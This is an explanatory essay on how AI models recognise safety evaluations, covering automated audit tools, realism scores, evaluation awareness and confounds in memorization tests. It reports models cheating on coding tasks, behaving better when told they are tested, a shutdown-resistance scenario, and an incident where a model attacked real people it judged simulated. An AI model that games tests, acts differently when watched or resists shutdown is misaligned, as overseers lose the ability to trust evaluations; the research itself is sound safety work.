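The leading models are also better at classifying transcripts. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, while the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The leading models could be reasoning better about purpose, but they could also be making better use of surface cues. Desai and colleagues found that recent closed models detect machine-written prose far more accurately than models from 2024 did. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, such a model might recognize DeepSeek's wording in the rewritten requests and call them tests because of that wording rather than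 their layout.

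## Does machine-written prose give a test away, or does the scenario?

In an automated audit, a language model writes nearly everything that the tested model reads, including the user's messages and the files it opens. If models recognize tests by detecting AI text, they should recognize these audits easily, and more human-sounding text should disguise them. In 2026, researchers tried making the text sound more human, which worked for single messages but not for whole conversations.

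### How one model simulates a world for another

In October 2025, Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source tool for such audits. It has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A researcher starts with a seed instruction, which briefly describes in plain language the behaviour to look for and a situation that might bring it out. The current version comes with more than 170 seed instructions, according to its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

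A language model called the auditor uses the seed instruction to invent a user and write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The auditor then talks with the tested model, called the target, over many turns. If the target tries to open a file or run a program, the auditor makes up the result, so neither has to exist. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception.

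The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, which it often does when the target refuses or says that it is being tested. One audit can so have several branches, and the rate of stated suspicion depends on which branches count. If a target voices suspicion in the first of two branches but not in the second, the rate is 0% when only the last branch counts, 100% when suspicion in any branch is enough, and 50% when the branches are averaged. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports all three rates.

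### Same task, simulated surroundings

The same study distinguishes two sources of evaluation awareness. Task cues come from what the researchers ask the model to do, and environment cues come from how well they simulate the surroundings. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives examples of both. Task cues include unusual authority, access to sensitive information and contradictory goals. Environment cues include implausible users, inconsistent tool results, obviously planted temptations and machine-written prose.

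Researchers can fix an environment cue, but they often can't remove a task cue without changing what the test measures. Task cues may also do less harm. If a model were given the same tasks in real use, it would be just as likely to treat them as a test, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This reasoning doesn't apply to high-stakes tasks that models don't yet perform in real use.

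To separate the two kinds of cue, the institute held the task constant. It collected its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarize each one. It then reran the tasks in a simulation built on Petri, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor. The simulation imitated the real Claude Code's system prompt and tools. The institute showed three Claude models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from an evaluation. The best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

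Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's messages and the tool results in every simulated session. If machine-written text were enough to expose a test, the three models should have done much better. Even the 62% may partly reflect the style of the replies, since Opus 4.5 wrote the replies in its simulated sessions and Sonnet 4.5 wrote them in the real ones.

The result may not carry over to chats, because a coding session contains little prose for a detector to classify. Most of the text is code and program output, and the user may type only a few short messages.

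When the institute used the same simulation for scenarios that gave a model a chance to sabotage safety research, all three models rated the transcripts as more test-like than real sessions. In their reasoning, they often pointed out that the situations were high-stakes and sensitive.

### Scoring realism in pairs

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned this kind of comparison into a score, the realism win rate. A judge model reads one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and ranks them by realism. For an audit transcript that the judge compares with *N* real ones, the win rate is

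$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is 1 if the judge takes the audit to be the more realistic of the *i*-th pair, and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that can't tell the two kinds apart gives about 50%, and one that always can gives 0%.

The win rate is closely related to the AUROC. If the judge gave every transcript a fixed realism score and always picked the transcript with the higher score, the average win rate would be one minus the AUROC for detecting tests. A win rate of 5% would then mean an AUROC of 0.95.

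Kissane and colleagues prefer this measure to two simpler ones. Counting how often the target says it is being tested misses any suspicion it doesn't state. Asking a judge to rate one transcript at a time produces false positives, since Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests. The ratings also clustered around a few values, so they might not show gradual improvements.

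### More human-sounding users

In companion work on chat audits, the same group tried to make the simulated user write like a person. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 describe the opening message of each of many conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real users' chats with ChatGPT. They then trained two base models to write a message from its description. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to act as an assistant. They did not train a third base model, Llama 3.1 405B, for this task, and instead put many examples in its prompt.

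Claude Opus 4.5 then had to tell each generated message from the real message that had the same description. Both messages fitted the description, so this tested little besides AI-text detection. The base models' messages fooled Opus 4.5 much more often than Haiku's did, even when Haiku had also been given many examples.

Next, the group let a Petri auditor use the Llama model to write its user messages. They ran ten audits on each of five scenarios that test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree too readily. Sonnet 4.5 judged the results against 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. When the judge saw only the first message of each transcript, using the Llama model raised the average win rate from 23% to 47%, making the messages nearly indistinguishable from real ones. The win rate did not improve when the judge saw the full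 transcripts.

The judge's written reasoning suggests why. With the generator, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour as a sign of a test in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%. It still cited harmful content and tidy story arcs at high rates. In a tidy story arc, the user's situation develops in neat steps that seem designed to probe the model.

The researchers also looked at cases where the judge mistook the real conversation for the test. It again often cited harmful content, but rarely a tidy arc or unrealistic user behaviour. A tidy arc therefore seems to distinguish these audits from real chats, while the judge cites harmful content as a sign of a test in both.

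A judge's stated reasons can be wrong, as Opus 5.5's were when it cited dates as evidence of human authorship. Only the full transcripts include replies, which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in the audits and ChatGPT wrote in WildChat, so the judge could also have told the transcripts apart by the style of the replies. One of the coding experiments counts against this explanation. When Kissane and colleagues changed the target from Sonnet 4.5 to DeepSeek V3.2, the win rate hardly changed, whichever of those two models was the judge.

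### Real code and real tools

For coding audits, Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They ran 50 audits across five scenarios in which the target could cheat on a programming task, and compared each transcript with 25 real Claude Code sessions. The library raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Giving the auditor only the real system prompts and tool definitions also raised it substantially.

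The audits became much more convincing even though the auditor, itself a model, still wrote the simulated user's messages. The improvement doesn't show that machine-written code had been the problem before, because real codebases are also larger and messier than invented ones. In a separate analysis of one scenario, the judge called the audits "too clean" much less often when the auditor had real resources. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

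The library included material that closely matched the scenarios, such as a real bug in the right kind of software. The win rate was only slightly lower with less relevant material. The resources also helped in three routine programming tasks that contained nothing suspicious, which suggests that they improve the environment whatever the scenario.

Real resources made much less difference in a high-stakes scenario that tested whether a model would resist being shut down. Kissane and colleagues compared these audits with 30 real transcripts, a third of them coding sessions and the rest WildChat conversations that were harmful or involved vulnerable users. Even with real resources, the win rate was near zero. Rewriting the seed instruction to be more detailed and realistic raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

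| Audit | What the judge saw | Change to the audit | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | First user message | Generator of user messages | 23% → 47% |
| Sycophancy | Full transcript | Generator of user messages | No improvement |
| Cheating on a programming task | Full transcript | Real prompts, tools and code | 4.6% → 32.8% |
| Resisting shutdown | Full transcript | Rewritten scenario | Near 0% → 15.0% |
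| Resisting shutdown | Full transcript | Real resources added to the rewritten scenario | 15.0% → 19.3% |

The win rates for different kinds of audit aren't directly comparable, because each kind had its own set of real transcripts. But the change within each row shows which part of the audit made it less realistic, and in the shutdown audits this was mainly the scenario.

All the judges in these experiments are models from 2025. Later models detect machine-written prose more accurately, so the user's messages may now make a test easier to recognize than they did then.

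### Real conversations that look like tests

A judge that treats harm as a sign of testing will also make mistakes about real use. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare the real transcripts in the mixed set with one another. Sonnet judged the Claude Code sessions the most realistic and the harmful WildChat conversations the least, with the transcripts involving vulnerable users in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the pattern depends partly on the judge.

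If harmful conversations between real users and a chatbot also lose most of their comparisons, the shutdown audits may have a near-zero win rate only because the real transcripts were less alarming than the audits, not because a judge found a flaw in the simulation. The mixed set partly corrects for this, but its harmful transcripts are chats, while the audits are coding sessions.

When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded to the opening messages of real harmful conversations, they said that they might be in a test only about 1% of the time. Nobody had asked them to look for a test here, so their verdicts as judges may overstate how suspicious they are in ordinary use.

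Mistaking something real for a simulation, the opposite of missing a test, can be serious. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the evaluation it was taking. When they re-created the situation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

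### When the order decides the winner

One weakness of the realism win rate is that it depends on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. In spring 2026, Menon compared ten Petri transcripts from two high-stakes scenarios with ten technical conversations from WildChat, showing each pair in both orders. Both judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, tended to find a transcript more realistic when it came second. Moving the Petri transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5.

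A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in a share *p* of pairs, and in the rest the audit wins at a rate *w*. The gap between the two orders is then *p*, and the win rate averaged over both orders is

$$W = \tfrac{p}{2} + (1-p)\,w$$

With *p* between 30% and 43%, an audit that never won on its content would still have a win rate of 15% to 22%. Showing every pair in both orders, as Menon recommends, makes comparisons fairer but does not remove this inflation.

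Menon also had the judges rate each transcript on its own, from 0 to 10, three times. No audit transcript had a higher average rating than the lowest-rated real one, which implies a win rate of 0%, or an AUROC of 1.0. In pairs, with both orders counted equally, the same audits won 28% to 45% of comparisons when Sonnet 4.5 was the judge and 4.4% to 7% when Opus 4.5 was. By the formula above, the order of the transcripts explains most of the Opus figure but not all of the Sonnet one, so seeing a second transcript must also have made Sonnet less certain in some other way.

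A constant preference for one position can't explain the increase from 4.6% to 32.8% in the coding audits, because at a win rate of 4.6% the judge could have been choosing by position in at most about 9% of pairs. The real resources must have made the judge less sure of the answer, even if order then decided some of the doubtful cases. But the 32.8% doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 had trouble recognizing the audits, since it is within the range Menon found for transcripts that the same model separated perfectly when it rated them alone.

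A stronger judge may not be fooled even when it compares transcripts in pairs. In a small trial with the two high-stakes scenarios, Menon gave the auditor the same kind of real resources and placed its transcripts second, the position that favours them. The judge, Opus 4.5, still identified the synthetic transcript in all 50 comparisons.

A tested model sees only its own conversation, with no real one to compare it with, so in that respect single ratings are closer to its situation than pairs are. But Menon's single ratings don't show whether the judges relied on the prose or the scenario. The WildChat conversations resembled the audits in complexity and subject but not in stakes, so a judge could have told them apart perfectly from the scenario alone.

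### Fewer stated suspicions

*Petri 2.0* instead measured how often the target's transcripts showed awareness of a test. Anthropic added a realism classifier, a language model that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends back any that seem implausible for rewriting. The researchers also revised the seed instructions by hand, adding concrete details and making the opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and later.

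They tested both changes on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that had shown awareness in 20% of transcripts would show it in about 10.5%. If the two changes worked independently, together they would remove about 51%, so their effects seem to overlap only slightly.

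Anthropic developed the changes by looking for cases in which models said they were being tested. It expects the changes to also reduce how often models recognize a test without saying so, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

The changes also led several models to take less initiative in the new audits, where initiative can include drastic actions that nobody requested. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to act because it now came later and among mundane material. A more realistic audit can therefore produce a lower rate of misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to the model's values or its awareness of the test.

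Stated awareness has since become a less reliable measure. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models that they were talking to a well-known researcher who leads the training of Claude's character. Compared with an ordinary user, this made 22 of the models less confident that they would act as they had said they would in an ethical dilemma. The newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity or the possibility of a test in fewer than 3% of their reasoning traces. In the same experiments, the older Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of traces and a possible test in 7.7%.

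Zhong and colleagues note that many alignment tests use invented people and companies. Their results suggest that such tests could miss behaviour that depends on who the user is, and making the invented user's prose more human wouldn't fix this.

Awareness rates are much higher in scenarios designed to test alignment. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The tasks may explain the difference, since Zhong and colleagues used questions about dilemmas and requests to grade short answers rather than full alignment audits.

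Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't state. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored high enough to connect this awareness to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

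### Whether a better disguise changes behaviour

If models behave well only because they recognize a test, a more realistic audit should catch more misbehaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated as the coding audits became more realistic. For the older Sonnet 3.7, cheating rose slightly, but with wide error bars. They point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested. An increase in the win rate to 32.8% might not cross such a threshold.

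A more direct approach is to tell the model that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was for raised the rate substantially if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it substantially if the purpose was wrong. All six models they studied did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

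The scenario is also more important than the prose because it suggests both that a conversation is a test and what the test is for. Machine-written messages can suggest that the conversation is a test, but they give little indication of its purpose. An ambiguous scenario can lead a model to optimize for the wrong thing.

At least one newer model seems to behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task that invites cheating, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. Because the line told the model outright that it was in a benchmark, the experiment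 doesn't show whether machine-written prose alone would reduce Fable 5.2's cheating as much.

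## Designing a test that separates the cue from the property

Better scoring can't separate memory from AI-text detection, at least when the score comes from a model's token probabilities. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that under idealized assumptions both tasks have the same best possible score:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

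Here $P_M(x)$ is the probability the model gives a text, and $P_Q(x)$ is the text's probability in human writing at large. The ratio is high when the model gives a text a higher probability than it has in human writing, which happens both when the model wrote the text and when it trained on it. The proof for membership assumes a model of unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly. Real models don't meet this assumption, but when Koike and colleagues tested methods from both fields on membership inference and AI-text detection, the methods' rankings on the two tasks still had a correlation of about 0.7. The best method for membership inference was Binoculars, which was built to detect AI text.

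*Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) shows how machine-written text can ruin a test. The study applied membership inference to GPT-Neo 2.7B, a model with public training data. When people had written all the Wikipedia texts, a loss-based score separated training texts from other texts with an AUROC of 0.66. When Llama 3.1 wrote the other texts, the AUROC fell to 0.20, so the score usually ranked machine-written text as more likely to be training data than the real training text. In a quiz with machine paraphrases as wrong options, a model that looks for human style scores higher because of the cue, while a model that goes by probability may score lower. Researchers have to build the test so that the cue doesn't predict the answer.

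### Options of the same origin

One way to separate the cue from the property is to give the right and wrong options the same kind of author. In the Harry Potter question, that would mean hiring people to write three more versions of the railway station paragraph at the same length. Detecting AI text would then not help a model choose the right option. The method is expensive, and it assumes that a model couldn't distinguish Rowling from the hired writers by other means. It probably could from her style, if it knows her other books.

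Random assignment removes even cues that nobody has thought of. If a coin toss decides which of two versions of a text goes into the training data, no feature of the text can predict the answer. This method works only for properties that the researcher can assign. It cannot be used to test which of two finished texts a model wrote, because their authorship is already fixed.

In a test of evaluation awareness, random assignment would remove the outward signs that a model needs to recognize a test. If a company randomly sent identical requests either to a test or to real use, no model could tell the two apart, however much it had learned about testing. Random assignment suits memorization best, because training can leave a trace in the model itself.

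### Hubble

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a set of open language models for studying memorization. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each has a "standard" version trained on ordinary web text and a "perturbed" version trained on the same text with book passages, biographies, test questions and paraphrases added. The additions replaced only 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller training set.

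The paraphrase test uses pairs of sentences with the same meaning from two existing collections, MRPC and PAWS. MRPC pairs come from news writing, so people probably wrote both versions. For PAWS, a program paraphrased Wikipedia sentences and Quora questions by swapping words or by translating them into another language and back. One version in a PAWS pair can therefore be more machine-made than the other.

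That difference can't bias the result, because the researchers chose at random which version of each pair to insert. They also randomized the number of copies, from none to 256, and inserted each copy whole between two ordinary documents. Before training, they kept the copy counts accurate by removing web documents that overlapped heavily with the longer inserted texts and dropping short inserted texts that already appeared in the web data.

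After training, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the two versions. An item counted as correct if the inserted version had the higher probability, so chance was 50%. The models began to score above chance at four copies. Correcting for length made little difference.

The standard twins trained on neither version, so they show how a model without the property responds to each pair. An outsider who tests a finished commercial model has no such twin. The perturbed model also provides its own comparison, because the version inserted into its training data was chosen at random. If the model favors one version for reasons unrelated to having trained on it, that version will be the inserted one only about half the time.

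A company could train a model on a text and still pass the test, because the model may not remember the text. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models generally memorized texts from fewer copies, and that training on more data weakened the memory of the same number of copies. When they inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not retained them.

However, the test measures probabilities rather than asking the model a question, and memory that shows up in one form may not show up in another. When Wei and colleagues inserted items from a reasoning test into the training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the model on the same items as completed sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Hubble shows how to make a fair comparison, but it doesn't show that a quiz answered with a single letter would detect the same memories.

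This approach requires control over training. The whole project used about 200,000 hours of A100 processor time, although a single 1-billion-parameter model needed about 1,130 hours.

### The Harry Potter question, rebuilt

To rebuild the question, a researcher who is about to train a model would have Claude write two rewordings of Rowling's paragraph from the same prompt. The researcher would toss a coin to choose which one goes into the training data, in perhaps 16 copies, and leave the other out. They would do the same for 399 more passages, with a new toss for each. After training, they would ask the model which version of each passage it has seen.

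Both options are now machine-written. One may still be closer to Rowling's famous wording, or sound more human, and a model may choose it for that reason. But the coin toss was equally likely to put either version into the training data, so a model that relies entirely on such cues is expected to score 50%.

With 400 pairs, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025$$

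or 2.5 points. A score of 56% lies 2.4 standard errors above chance. A model without any memory of the inserted versions would do that well a little less than 1% of the time. The calculation holds even if all 400 passages come from one book and the model has the same taste in all of them, because the tosses are independent.

The toss would make the test fair even if one option were Rowling's own paragraph and the other a paraphrase, but the test would be much less sensitive than one whose options have the same origin. Suppose a model remembers 12% of the inserted versions and guesses on the rest, which gives a score of 56%. If it can also spot the human version in 80% of pairs and always picks it, using memory only in the other 20%, its expected score drops to 51.2%. The researcher would need 10,000 pairs to put that score 2.4 standard errors above chance.

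### A reference model

A researcher can't toss a coin for a book already in print, but could look for a second model that spots paraphrases as well as the first and never trained on the book. Giving both models the quiz on the same passages avoids comparing old books with new ones. The earlier formula for the share of passages remembered still applies, with the second model's guess rate replacing the rate on new books.

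The researcher can check that the models detect paraphrases equally well by comparing them on books that neither could have seen. Even a small difference can skew the estimate of what the tested model remembers. If the tested model scored 65% on a book it had never seen and the reference model scored 60%, the formula would give 12.5% as the share of the book it remembers, when the true share is zero.

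Suitable reference models are rare. A model old enough to have missed the book will usually be worse at detecting machine-written text, because detection has improved quickly, and a model as capable as the tested one has probably trained on much the same data.

Matching the tested and reference models in general ability isn't enough either. One method that Naseh and Mireshghallah tried corrects the tested model's loss with that of a reference model. On Wikipedia, its AUROC was 0.61 whether people or GPT-3.5 had written the non-training texts, but 0.06 when GPT-Neo, the tested model, had written them. On scientific papers, replacing human text with GPT-3.5's raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.89, although the method had not become any better at recognizing training data. The paraphraser's writing must be equally predictable to both models, so the tested model should never write the wrong options.

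In tests of self-preference, an outside judge can serve as the reference. Barkhordar and Thapa let models X and Y judge pairs of their own programs, then gave the same pairs in the same order to a third model, Z. Model X's self-preference is then

$$\Delta_X = P(X \text{ chosen} \mid X \text{ judges}) - P(X \text{ chosen} \mid Z \text{ judges})$$

If X's program is better, Z should choose it too, and the difference should be near zero. This assumes that Z doesn't favor either author, so using a judge from the same family as X would hide some of the bias. X's general preferences can also produce a difference, even if X doesn't recognize the program as its own.

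The same idea works for self-recognition if Z has to say which text X wrote. If Z does as well as X, X has shown no knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks.

### Crossing the cue with the property

When a researcher can't assign the property, the next option is to collect all four combinations of cue and property, as Devbunova did with layout and purpose. Let $s_{pc}$ be the share of items that the model calls tests, where *p* is 1 for real tests and *c* is 1 for benchmark layout. The effect of purpose is

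$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{11} - s_{01}) + (s_{10} - s_{00})\big]$$

and the effect of layout is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{11} - s_{10}) + (s_{01} - s_{00})\big]$$

By this calculation, purpose moved the verdicts of Devbunova's usual linear probe by about 2 points and layout by about 97.

Items for the two unusual combinations are hard to find. Devbunova had a language model sort users' requests into three kinds of exam question and a leftover category, then used a model to rewrite only the requests that fitted an exam format. The rewritten requests may therefore differ in topic from the rest. Rewriting also replaced the old surface cue with a new one that the other requests lack.

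Passing all four groups through the same rewriter would fix the second problem. To test AI-text detection in particular, the design needs human-written and machine-written versions of both tests and real requests. Real machine-written requests exist because companies send them to models automatically. A two-factor design controls for only one cue, and each additional cue doubles the number of groups.

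### Simple rules and questions without a question

A simple rule, such as "choose the longer text", shows how well a model could score by using a cue and no other knowledge. Barkhordar and Thapa used seven such rules. On GPT-5's pairs with Grok, the length rule scored 97.5%, well above GPT-5's own score. Rules take almost no compute to run, but they catch only the cues that someone thought to write down. Reporting the best of seven rules also slightly overstates how well the rules work, because one of them may have done well by luck.

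A more general baseline is to hide part of each item, which for ordinary exam questions means deleting the question and leaving the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four open models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. The study found little sign that the models had memorized the test questions.

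Llama 2 70B got the highest score, 58.5%, on HellaSwag, which asks for the right continuation of a short text. HellaSwag was the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues suspect that this difference in style gave the answers away, and advise test makers to produce all the text in the same way. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that style was the cause.

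In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose answers from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. On an imitation of MMLU in which a model wrote both the questions and all the options, it scored 61%. So having one author write every option isn't enough if that author writes right and wrong answers differently.

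Training matters, because the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without training it. The trained classifier also picked up cues that earlier repairs had left in. Other researchers had filtered HellaSwag to create GoldenSwag, which was meant to be harder to answer from the options alone, but the classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

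A model may not use a shortcut even when one is available. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 questions to test whether models still rely on the options when they can also see the question, and found no such reliance in 12 models. A model that answers correctly without the question may also be doing more than following a shallow cue. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, it may pick the can because that is the only drink, or because it worked out that the question was about recycling.

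*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines such reasoning in newer models. GPT-5 got 55.7% of grade-school science questions right from the options alone. When a model tried to guess the missing question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

In one item about how to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model answered incorrectly. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they guess differs from the original.

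Another precaution is to let models reason only before they see the answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared ways of presenting questions to 27 models on 15 benchmarks. When models reasoned only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do much better than they did without options, because they exploited information in the options.

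Neither precaution applies directly to a memorization quiz, where the model has to recognize one of the options. It can't reason about four passages before it sees them, and a model that remembers Rowling's paragraph could still pick it with the question deleted.

A better baseline keeps the options but changes the question to "Which of these did a person write?" If the model does as well on this question as on the original, detection could explain its whole score. But a model might also answer the new question from memory, so the baseline can overstate detection. A small classifier avoids that problem if it is trained to pick out the original passage in books published after its pretraining data ended, then tested on other new books. Its accuracy measures how strong the cue is, but not whether the tested model uses it.

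A researcher can also remove the options and ask the model for a missing word, as Ravichander and colleagues did with words that were hard to predict. The model then can't use wrong options as clues, but it may still guess the word from general knowledge of the plot.

### Several paraphrasers

Using several models to write the wrong options shows whether a result depends on one model's writing style. In DE-COP, Claude 2.1's AUROC changed with the paraphraser. Naseh and Mireshghallah's five generators give a wider range. When text from those models replaced human text, the loss-based AUROC ran from 0.20 to 0.43 on Wikipedia and from 0.32 to 0.69 on scientific papers. Depending on the generator, a researcher who tried only one on the papers could have concluded that the method worked moderately well or that it failed badly.

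The paraphrasers need to come from different labs, and each one increases the number of questions to run. Even if the results agree completely across paraphrasers, this rules out only the explanation that the tested model recognizes one paraphraser's style. The main confound remains because the model may still be distinguishing the human-written original from machine-written paraphrases.

### Normalizing style

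Normalization removes a cue from every text, for example by stripping comments from programs. If the texts are programs, a researcher can run them to check that they still work. Even so, Barkhordar and Thapa had to correct their normalizer twice and repeat several hundred judgments. The normalizer also left some of the original text in place, such as error messages.

Rewritten prose can't be checked by running it, as rewritten code can. The usual method is to have one model rewrite all the text, but this adds that model's own style and can change the content. Bias can even increase afterwards, as it did when judges' answers were paraphrased.

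Normalization can also remove the property being tested. A memorization quiz asks about exact wording, so rewriting the original passage removes what the model is supposed to remember. In a test of self-recognition, style may be the only evidence a model has of its authorship, so a fall to chance after normalization would not convince defenders of the inclusive view that the model can't recognize its own text. Normalization is safest in tests of self-preference, because a judge of quality should give the same verdict when only the style changes.

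### Positions and response habits

Models favour certain positions, and some say "yes" more readily than others. Showing each pair in both orders takes twice as many questions, and showing four options in all 24 orders, as DE-COP does, takes 24 times as many. Four orders would be enough to put the original once under each letter. Random order needs no extra questions and works well over many items. In Barkhordar and Thapa's pairs, one model chose the first program 29% of the time and another 75%, but averaging the accuracies for the two positions never changed a result by more than 1.5 points.

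Everything else in the prompt needs the same treatment, including the order of any names, which once let judges score up to 99% without judging the code. Results for yes-or-no questions should include separate "yes" rates for positive and negative cases alongside balanced accuracy, because these rates show whether a model ever labels a text as its own. These steps do not affect cues in the texts themselves.

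### Positive controls

The controls above make it harder for a model without the property to score well, but they can also lower the score of a model that has it. A result at chance may therefore mean that the model lacks the property or that the test can no longer detect it. To tell these apart, the researcher runs the test on a case where the property is certainly present.

Hubble provides such cases for membership inference. The next table gives the highest AUROC that any of four standard methods reached on passages from little-read books, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

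| Copies in the training data | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

The positive control has to be about as hard as the real case. A researcher who used only texts with 256 copies as the control would conclude that the methods work perfectly, even though they barely work on a text that appears once.

For the other properties, the researcher usually has to create the positive case, a model known to have the property. Fine-tuning can teach a model to recognize its own text, and Donnelly and colleagues trained a model that marks its answer when it notices a test. Such models may rely on more obvious signs than an ordinary model would, so a test that works on them could still miss the property in an ordinary model. A test that fails on them can't support any conclusion about models in general.

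### What an outsider can do

An author can't insert text into a company's training data, but a publisher can decide what to put online. Before release, it could prepare two versions of each paragraph, publish one chosen by coin toss and keep the other private. If a company later trains on the publication, its model should pick the published versions more often than the private ones. The publisher can test each pair with a two-option question, so it doesn't need the model's token probabilities. The arithmetic is the same as for the rebuilt Harry Potter question.

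Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, tested a related scheme called SPECTRA. A language model writes ten paraphrases of each document. The publisher releases one and keeps the original, then later compares how the suspect model and a reference model score the two versions. The test needs token probabilities, so for a closed model Shetty and colleagues suggest that a neutral party with access, such as one appointed by a court, could run it.

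In this scheme the released version is always a machine paraphrase and the withheld one never is, so the confound returns. When the released paraphrase was picked at random from the ten, the test falsely flagged a model that had never trained on the Wikipedia text, with a p-value of 0.00002. Chance alone should produce so strong a result only once in 50,000 tests. SPECTRA therefore favours paraphrases whose score is close to the original's. With this change, it detected training on all four collections of text, with p-values of 2 in a trillion or lower, while the p-values for text the model had not trained on all stayed above the cut-off of 0.0001.

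Three of those four untrained collections still had p-values between 0.003 and 0.02. Values that low should be rare without training, so matching the scores probably doesn't remove all of the difference between paraphrases and originals. The strict cut-off prevented false alarms here, but nobody knows whether it would with other models. Choosing between two versions of the same origin by coin toss would make the p-value exact without a reference model.

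An earlier scheme, STAMP, comes closer to that design. It makes several machine rewordings of each document, publishes one and keeps the others private. In Shetty and colleagues' comparison, it raised no false alarms at the strict cut-off, but it also detected none of the four collections the model was trained on. They ran the comparison on an existing model with only 410 million parameters, which they trained further instead of training one from scratch.

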